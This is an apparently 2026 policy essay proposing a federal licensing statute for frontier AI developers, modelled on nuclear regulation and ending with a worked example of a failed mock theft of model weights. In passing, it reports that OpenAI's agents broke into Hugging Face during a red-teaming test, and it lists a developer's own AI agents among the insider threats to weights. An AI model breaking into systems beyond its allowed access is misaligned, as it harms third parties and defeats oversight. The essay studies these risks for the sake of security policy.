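Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI (*Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, was one of the first detailed academic treatments of such regulation. It argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse, and that models spread quickly once they exist. It calls for safety standards, registration with the government and enforcement, which could include licensing the release of models and possibly their development. It also warns that regulators could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up.

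Later proposals described the procedure in more detail. *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows from the federal certification of aircraft, proposes that a developer show its security measures and get approval before training a model above a computing threshold. The regulator and the company would then agree on experiments to show that the finished model was safe to release. This resembles the step-by-step licensing of reactors. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes three kinds of license, starting with one for training above 10^25 calculations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

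*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements that would show a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments to test each one. This is a serious objection to licensing models for safety, but a weaker one to licensing a company's security, because a regulator can test security by staging mock thefts. A failed mock theft would not prove that the weights were safe, but it would give the regulator concrete evidence to judge.

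Hatz's review covers a broader dispute over whether nuclear comparisons are useful. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead it, and that people disagree about its risks far more than they disagreed about the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. She is right about research, but a legislator who wants to copy a particular rule still needs the two cases to be alike in the respects that make that rule work.

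She found the most optimism in a fairly new group of studies on domestic safety regulation. Some recommend that developers prove their risks are below a set level, much as a reactor owner must give the NRC grounds to find that protection is adequate. These studies concentrate on risk management, oversight, liability and accident reporting. As she summarizes them, they give much less coverage to guards, staff vetting and protected information, the parts of the nuclear regime that bear most directly on theft.

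By June 2026 OpenAI wanted something weaker than a license. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), it published a federal framework on June 2, the day after the White House issued its executive order on AI. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that the company supported mandatory federal evaluations before release but argued that regulators should not decide whether a model could go on sale. Koonin also prefers disclosure to approval before release, and notes that the June order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

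Evaluation without a veto would avoid the delays that critics of licensing fear. But a regulator could do little if it found that a company's model weights were badly protected and the company refused to fix the problem. A fine might be enough to make a small firm comply, while a company that expected billions from a new model might pay it and go ahead anyway.

### Delay, capture and the advantage of size

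Koonin's strongest objection to slowing AI development is that other countries would not slow down with the United States. He calls regulation that holds back only Western developers "strategic abdication". Security rules are different, because a rival that steals an American model gains years of work for little money. Koonin himself lists securing model weights among his priorities. Slow or badly designed licensing could still do more harm than the thefts it prevented, so his objection is a good reason to set deadlines for the regulator.

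Licensing can also favor the large companies it is meant to control. If a required security program cost $50 million a year, it would take half the budget of a developer that spends $100 million, but only 0.5 percent of the budget of one that spends $10 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger largely avoids this by exempting small companies. But it would leave those companies' models unprotected and give firms near the threshold a reason to stay below it.

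Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent by design. The government has few people who understand frontier models as well as the companies do. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), David Victor points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island so that experts from different companies could inspect one another's plants. Victor, who sits on the institute's advisory board, credits it with improving safety and economic performance, and thinks AI developers should build something similar.

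Peer review could solve the shortage of experts, but AI companies compete more directly than utilities do, and Victor admits that few would want to lend key staff or expose their methods. He suggests hiring independent engineers instead. He adds that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear government intervention, and that Washington seems no longer able to make that threat credible. The nuclear institute has always worked alongside an agency that could shut a plant, so its example supports using peer review in addition to licensing, not in place of it.

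AI companies are already part of the pressure on the NRC to loosen its rules. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the companies' demand for electricity has pushed regulators to reconsider established safety standards, and that their investments in nuclear suppliers may create conflicts of interest. The reactor industry was asking for lighter rules long before it had AI customers. But if AI companies had their own regulator, they would lobby it with more money and experience than most young industries have.

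The president could capture the regulator too. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants a commission of about five members, like the NRC, and thinks there is a good argument for making it independent. He doubts that Congress still has the constitutional power to make it independent, because the Supreme Court has largely ended the independence of such agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. A president could promise not to dismiss members without cause, but no court would enforce the promise.

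Refusing to create a licensing power that a president could abuse may not keep the president out of licensing decisions. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, argues that the Trump administration has already built a de facto licensing system for AI models without a law from Congress and without publishing its framework. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and court appeals would at least give a company grounds to challenge a refusal it thought was political.

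## What a licensing statute for frontier AI developers would have to contain

On June 12, 2026, the federal government told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two of its models. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the directive relied on export control powers and that, by Anthropic's account, the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, and it had to keep them off for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

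The directive shows roughly how far existing law reaches. Export controls let the government decide which foreigners may receive a technology. Neither they nor any other federal law stops an American company from training a model without permission or keeping the weights on a badly protected server. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs, but it didn't require them to get a license, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

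### Why an agency cannot do this alone

An agency that tried to build a licensing system out of an old statute would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a question of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. A rule against training AI models without a license would be an obvious target for a challenge under this principle, known as the major questions doctrine. *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes, so the agency could not rely on that deference to defend the rule.

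Even the NRC has been challenged under the major questions doctrine. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit threw out the agency's license for a private storage site for spent fuel in West Texas, partly on the ground that Congress had not clearly authorized it. The Supreme Court reversed in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) because the challengers had no right to sue, and did not decide whether the agency had the power to issue the license.

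A modern Congress would therefore be unwise to copy section 161 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the NRC set whatever standards it finds "necessary or desirable". The statute itself should require licenses, specify which developers need them, and allow the regulator to refuse them. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to let an agency define a particular term. One of the Court's examples was a 1974 nuclear law on reporting a "substantial safety hazard", a term Congress told the NRC to define by regulation. An AI statute could use the same wording for terms whose definitions will need to change, such as "covered model".

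### The licensed activity and its trigger

Section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act bans making, acquiring, possessing or using a reactor without a license. An AI statute needs to cover almost the same acts. If it required a license only for releasing a model, the requirement would come too late, because a thief can copy the weights during training. It would also have to extend beyond training to cover a company that bought a finished model.

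A licensing statute would have to define which models it covers, which is difficult. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, sets financial thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that training must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and that an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That test would miss a developer that kept its best model for its own use, even though a foreign intelligence service might want that model most.

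Computing power is a better starting point, because a company knows before training begins whether it will cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 calculations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under it by doing more of the work after the first training run. But a licensing statute must also cover a small company that matches an older dangerous model with far less computing. The regulator could designate such a model after testing it, and the company would then have 90 days to apply for a license. The regulator should also be able to lower or raise the threshold with a few months' notice.

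A company of forty people could not afford the required defenses, but it could store its weights with a licensed cloud company and work on them through remote sessions. Cloud companies that hold weights would need their own licenses anyway, since the regulator would otherwise have to inspect them through their customers.

A ban on holding models without a license would immediately put every leading developer in violation if it took effect all at once, because they already hold their models. A company that files a complete application on time should get a temporary license until the regulator decides.

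#### Developers that want to publish

The First Amendment matters most for the publication of weights, because requiring a license to publish them could look like requiring government permission to speak. Congress could put publication in its own clause with the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof. The licensing statute should also provide that the security duties survive if a court strikes down the publication clause. People who hold weights that are already public should be exempt from those duties, because guarding their copies would not keep the weights secret.

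### The protection standard and cost

Congress could copy the two tiers of the Atomic Energy Act. The regulator would require a minimum level of security regardless of cost, and could require improvements beyond it only if they justified their cost. It would be better to define the minimum by whether the model weights are adequately protected against the attacker the regulator has described than by the harm a theft would cause.

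A minimum security standard may demand protection that no company can provide. If the White House believed the country needed a model to stay ahead of China, the regulator would face great pressure to find weaker protection adequate. The statute could relieve that pressure by letting the president waive the standard in writing for up to a year, with a copy to Congress. The president would then take responsibility for the risk, and the regulator could still report truthfully that the protection was inadequate.

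### The defined attacker and the government's share

The NRC's design basis threat is the model here, and the main question is how much of it Congress should write. Since the NRC was free to leave out the air attacks that Congress had told it to consider, an AI statute should require the regulator to include:

- an employee or contractor with legitimate access;
- the developer's own AI agents;
- a routine operation by a leading state hacking agency, which is RAND's SL4 attacker;
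- any of these working together.

The regulator would fill in the details, such as the attackers' tools and budget, in a protected document that it reviews every year. The statute should also rule out any equivalent of 10 CFR 50.13.

Defending against attackers above that level would be the government's responsibility. The statute would need to spell out that responsibility as specific duties, because under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) a court can order an agency to take a specific action but not to do its job better. A sentence such as "the intelligence agencies shall assist licensees" would be almost impossible to enforce. If the statute instead required the agencies to give every licensee a classified threat briefing by March 1 each year, a missed briefing could be challenged in court the next day.

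If an agency misses its deadline for briefing a company and a thief then uses a method the briefing would have covered, the statute should also bar the regulator from fining the company for the theft.

### Orders

Two proposals differ on who should be able to stop a developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would issue the order and a court would review it later. According to CNA, a draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would instead require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model.

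Judging from the NRC's orders of 2002 and 2003, the statute should probably set different limits on the regulator's power for different kinds of order. The regulator should be able to order a company to fix a software flaw without a judge's approval, because the fix costs the company little and the flaw may let someone steal the model's weights within hours. Mistakenly shutting down a model that millions of people use would do far more damage, so the regulator could order a shutdown for up to five days, after which only a judge could extend it.

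The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains several details worth copying:

- An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and helps to evade it.
- It would normally extend to fine-tuned or compressed versions of the model, and to new models trained largely on its outputs.
- The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger were too urgent, and the Secretary would have to explain that urgency in writing.
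- The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The written explanation also answers the due process objection. After the June directive, Anthropic had to guess from spoken comments what the government was worried about, which made the problem harder to fix or contest. If part of the reason is classified, the regulator could show that part to a company lawyer with a security clearance.

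The statute should make these powers apply in all settings, including tests. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", but in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test and caused the company real harm.

### Staff checks and the right to appeal

Congress would have to write an equivalent of section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act that names the people whose FBI records a developer may check. It should cover everyone who can read or move the model weights, including contractors and the cloud company's administrators. The limits in 10 CFR 73.57 on using old arrests and dismissed charges should be in the statute itself, so that a regulator could not drop them to save money.

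The government would investigate the few employees who could copy the weights by themselves and decide whether to clear them, as it does at fuel plants. Those decisions could rest on secret evidence. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer lost his job at a private defense contractor after the government withdrew his clearance, relying on informants he never saw. The Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized such a procedure. Congress could authorize it now, but it should decide openly whether someone may lose a job because of secret intelligence.

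The statute should let an employee who is refused access to model weights appeal to a panel independent of both the company and the regulator. It should not simply borrow the security clearance system, because courts rarely review the merits of clearance decisions, a practice that follows from *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). An advocate with a clearance could see the secret evidence and argue for the employee, even if the employee could not see all of it. The statute should also say that a refusal removes only access to the weights, so the company could keep the person in another job.

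Without a procedure of this kind, the government may exclude whole groups of people. Its June directive barred every foreign employee of Anthropic from the two models, with no attempt to work out which employees, if any, posed a risk.

### Protected security information

Section 147 is a good model for this clause, including its limits on secrecy, but the AI version should be narrower. Section 147 covers people who "produce" the information as well as those who receive it, so it could apply to an outside researcher who found a weakness independently. The AI statute should cover only information that someone obtained, directly or through others, from a licensee or the government under the licensing system.

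In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call of public importance, because he had played no part in the recording. A law that punished a reporter for printing a leaked test result would face the same First Amendment objection, so the penalties should fall on the person who broke the duty of secrecy.

Employees also need a safe way to report poor security. Rules protecting security information should never prevent anyone from telling the regulator, its inspector general or Congress that a developer's security is poor. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, a guard who filmed his colleagues sleeping had to go to a television station because nobody else had acted.

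### Mandatory testing

The NRC cut back its exercises under section 170D, so Congress should specify in the AI statute who runs the mock thefts, how often they take place, and what the regulator publishes. It might require at least one unannounced mock theft a year for each licensee.

The statute must also expressly authorize the testers, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime. The authorization must cover the cloud company's systems too, because its other customers have not consented to the tests.

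The Fourth Amendment also limits what the government can demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court noted that it had recognized only four industries, including gun dealing and mining, as so closely regulated that officials may search them without a warrant. Courts would probably not add AI development to that list, at least at first. The statute could therefore make consent to testing a condition of the license and provide a warrant procedure for companies that refuse.

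The statute would also have to say who pays if a mock attack goes wrong and takes a hospital's AI service offline. The FRONTIER Act would protect its licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to get anyone to do the work. For mock attacks, a small fund to compensate outsiders would be fairer than making them bear the cost of a test they did not know about.

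### Penalties, suspension and the weights

A fixed daily fine is too small for the largest developers and possibly ruinous for the smallest. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, a company that spends $30 billion a year on AI would lose about 0.003 percent of that amount each day. If the maximum were 0.05 percent of annual AI spending, the same company would face fines of up to $15 million a day, and a company that spends $100 million would face up to $50,000 a day.

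Under section 234, the Attorney General has to sue to collect an unpaid NRC fine. This requirement is worth keeping in an AI statute because the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud without a jury trial. It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to other agencies, but a fine should survive a similar challenge if the government collects it in court and the company can have a jury.

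The regulator also needs the power to suspend or revoke a license, as the NRC has under section 186. Federal law already requires agencies to give a licensee notice and a chance to comply first, unless the violation is willful or public safety requires immediate action. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further and, according to ExecutiveGov, includes what its text calls a "corporate death penalty".

A developer that loses its license or goes bankrupt still has its model weights, and its creditors may want to sell them. A shut reactor still contains fuel, so its owner must keep guarding the fuel and must have set aside money to dismantle the plant. The statute should likewise keep a developer's security duties in force until it has deleted every copy of the weights or moved it to another licensee. It should also ban any transfer without the regulator's consent, as section 184 of the Atomic Energy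 Act does for reactor licenses, and require each developer to set aside enough money to guard the weights for a year after it closes.

### Fees

The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the cost of handling the annual statements, not testing. A licensing agency would need much more money. If the agency cost $150 million a year and the licensed companies together spent $150 billion a year on AI, a fee of 0.1 percent of each company's AI spending would cover its budget. The largest companies would pay tens of millions of dollars, and a company spending $100 million on AI would pay $100,000.

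Congress does not have to set the exact fee rate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone charge that Congress had told an agency to keep "sufficient" for its purpose. The Court read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The statute should let the regulator spend the fees without waiting for a yearly appropriation, at least for testing.

### Hearings and court review

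Under section 189, anyone whose interest a licensing decision may affect can ask for a hearing, but the NRC decides whom to admit. That decision also affects who can sue, because under *NRC v. Texas* only a "party" to the NRC's proceeding may challenge the license in court. The NRC had refused to admit one challenger, a landowners' company, and Texas had only submitted comments, so neither could argue in court that the license was unlawful.

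An AI statute could instead let anyone who submitted written evidence sue over the final decision. The Constitution would still require challengers to show a concrete injury, and few people could prove that a future theft of model weights would harm them, though a state or a cloud company might. Trial-type hearings for every application would be a mistake, since they would take months and reveal security details.

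The FRONTIER Act's procedure for challenging emergency orders is reasonable once a case reaches court, but a developer could wait 45 days or more before reaching a judge. The developer would first have a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show "adequate evidence" for it. The federal district court in Washington would hear every court challenge and would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and any appeal would have to follow within thirty days of the judgment.

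The statute also has to address delay by the regulator. It could give the agency 180 days to decide on an application, then let the applicant ask a court to order a decision within thirty more. An existing developer could keep working under its temporary license while it waits. This would be better than approving or refusing applications automatically when the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would give companies a reason to overwhelm the agency with paperwork, and automatic refusal would punish them for the agency's delay.

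### State law

Section 274, which Congress added to the Atomic Energy Act in 1959, lets the NRC hand over regulation of some nuclear materials to states but keeps reactors under federal control. States may still regulate nuclear activities "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

In the 1983 *Pacific Gas* case, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants, which applied until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. A ban based on safety would have been invalid, because federal law occupies the whole field of nuclear safety. But the Court accepted the state's explanation that it was worried about the cost of plants that might have to close when they ran out of room for waste. The following year, in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee*, the Court allowed a jury to punish a nuclear company under state law for contaminating a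 worker, even though federal law governed the plant's safety.

A test based on a state's purpose is easy to get around because any legislature can cite an economic reason for a security rule. The FRONTIER Act instead lists subjects that states could not regulate, such as incident reporting and outside audits, and lets states keep general laws and rules that protect children. That is clearer, but the bill would block state rules on those subjects without giving developers a federal license.

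The fairest time for federal law to take over is when the regulator approves a company's security plan. From then on, no state could tell that company how to guard its weights, because a network can't be built to several conflicting designs at once. State laws would apply in full until then, and people harmed by a developer could sue it before and after approval. The bill's sponsors considered a much blunter rule in their June draft, which would have preempted state rules for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast.

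Timing matters because states may move faster than Congress, according to Lau and colleagues, who report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November.

States could also help enforce the federal standard. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue for federal penalties, so a state could act against a developer even if the federal regulator chose not to.

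### Independence after Trump v. Slaughter

The law that created the NRC lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress can probably no longer give an AI commission that protection. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that independent agencies had relied on.

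The Court decided only the case before it, but its reasoning extends well beyond that case. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority treated writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power, which the president must be able to control. An AI licensing agency would write rules, decide applications and go to court. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor's dissent listed the NRC among the agencies whose removal protections are now in doubt. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would not have.

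Some lawmakers still want an independent regulator. Crowell & Moring reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency. Congress would have to secure that independence by other means, and the Congressional Research Service suggests several, including Senate confirmation, quorum requirements, and supermajority votes.

A party limit may not keep a commission bipartisan if its quorum is low. The NRC can act with three of its five members present, and no more than three may belong to one party. If three belonged to the president's party, the president could dismiss the other two and still have a working commission. After Trump dismissed the two Democrats at the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, two Republicans were left to run it. If an AI commission with the same party limit needed four members to act, at least one of them would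 have to come from outside the president's party.

Under that rule, a president could paralyze the commission by refusing to fill seats, leaving it unable to respond to a theft. Congress could require four votes only when the commission wants to weaken security, for example by changing a licensee's security plan or the definition of the attacker that licensees must defend against. The chair alone could tighten security in an emergency, and every existing duty would stay in force if the commission had too few members to vote. Presidents who dislike the rules could still appoint commissioners who don't enforce them.

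The FRONTIER Act offers less protection. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint its under secretary for AI security without a Senate vote. The Court left open whether the president can dismiss such lower officials directly, but the president can dismiss the Secretary at will in any case.

This makes it more important to put duties in the statute. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in his concurrence that a president would probably veto any bill that reduced his power over an agency, so Congress might need two-thirds of both chambers to take the power back. Congress will therefore have the most influence over an AI regulator when it creates one.

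### An invented developer, from application to a failed test

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, spends $3 billion a year on AI and runs its models in a cloud provider's data centers. When the statute takes effect, the company already holds a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It applies on day 80, within the 90 days allowed, and receives a temporary license.

The application has to list every copy of the weights and everyone who can read them. The company finds 41 copies, some on forgotten test servers, and deletes 29. It also finds that 300 people can read the weights, most of them engineers who received broad access years ago and never needed it. The company moves 180 of them to remote sessions, where they can run experiments without direct access to the file.

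That leaves 120 people to vet. The company checks their identities, past jobs and references, and the FBI finds criminal records for nine. Six of the nine have only an old arrest with no known outcome, which the company may not use as its sole reason to refuse them. It clears seven of the nine and refuses two.

Twenty of the 120 could copy the weights without anyone else's approval, so the government investigates them. It denies one engineer access because it has intelligence that a foreign agency approached her. She appeals, and an advocate with a security clearance argues that she reported the approach herself. The appeal panel agrees and restores her access. The other 1,880 employees are not subject to this process.

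Inspectors then discover that fifteen administrators at the cloud company can read the disks, so the developer encrypts the weights to prevent this. The regulator approves the security plan and issues the license on day 240, 160 days after the application. Among other things, the developer commits in the plan to limit all data leaving the servers that hold the weights to a total of one megabyte per second. The annual fee is $3 million.

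The regulator's team attacks eleven months later, and only three executives know about it. The team has placed a one-terabyte dummy file beside the real weights.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | The testers trick a contractor into giving up a password. |
| Week 3 | They find a backup service that sends data to another region at 100 megabytes per second, outside the limit. |
| Day 20, 1:00 a.m. | They start copying the dummy file. |
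| Day 20, 3:47 a.m. | They have the whole file. Under the promised limit it would have taken more than eleven days. |
| Day 21, 5:00 a.m. | The company's monitoring staff notice the traffic, about 25 hours after the copying ended. |

Four people did this in three weeks, so the company failed against an attacker far weaker than the one its license requires it to stop. It can't blame the government's share of the defense, because the company opened the backup link itself and a classified warning would not have closed it.

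The regulator records a failure and orders the company to close the link that day and search its logs for signs of a real theft. Customers are unaffected because the other connections are within the limit. The regulator also bars the company from starting its next large training run until it passes a second test, to be held within 60 days. The company asks a judge to lift that part of the order, arguing that the delay will let a rival overtake it. The judge hears the case four days later and leaves the order in place.

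The company is fined for breaking its security plan, not for failing the test, so it has less reason to argue over the testers' methods. An engineer opened the backup link, and the company closed it 40 days later. The maximum daily fine is 0.05 percent of annual spending, which for this company is $1.5 million, or $60 million over the 40 days. The NRC's current maximum for the same period would be about $14.9 million. The regulator proposes $12 million because the company handed over its logs at once, and the company pays without asking for a jury.

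At the end of the year, the regulator reports that one licensed developer failed its test, without describing the weakness. If the developer also fails the second test, the regulator can suspend its license. The developer would then have to stop running the model but would still have to guard all twelve copies of the weights.
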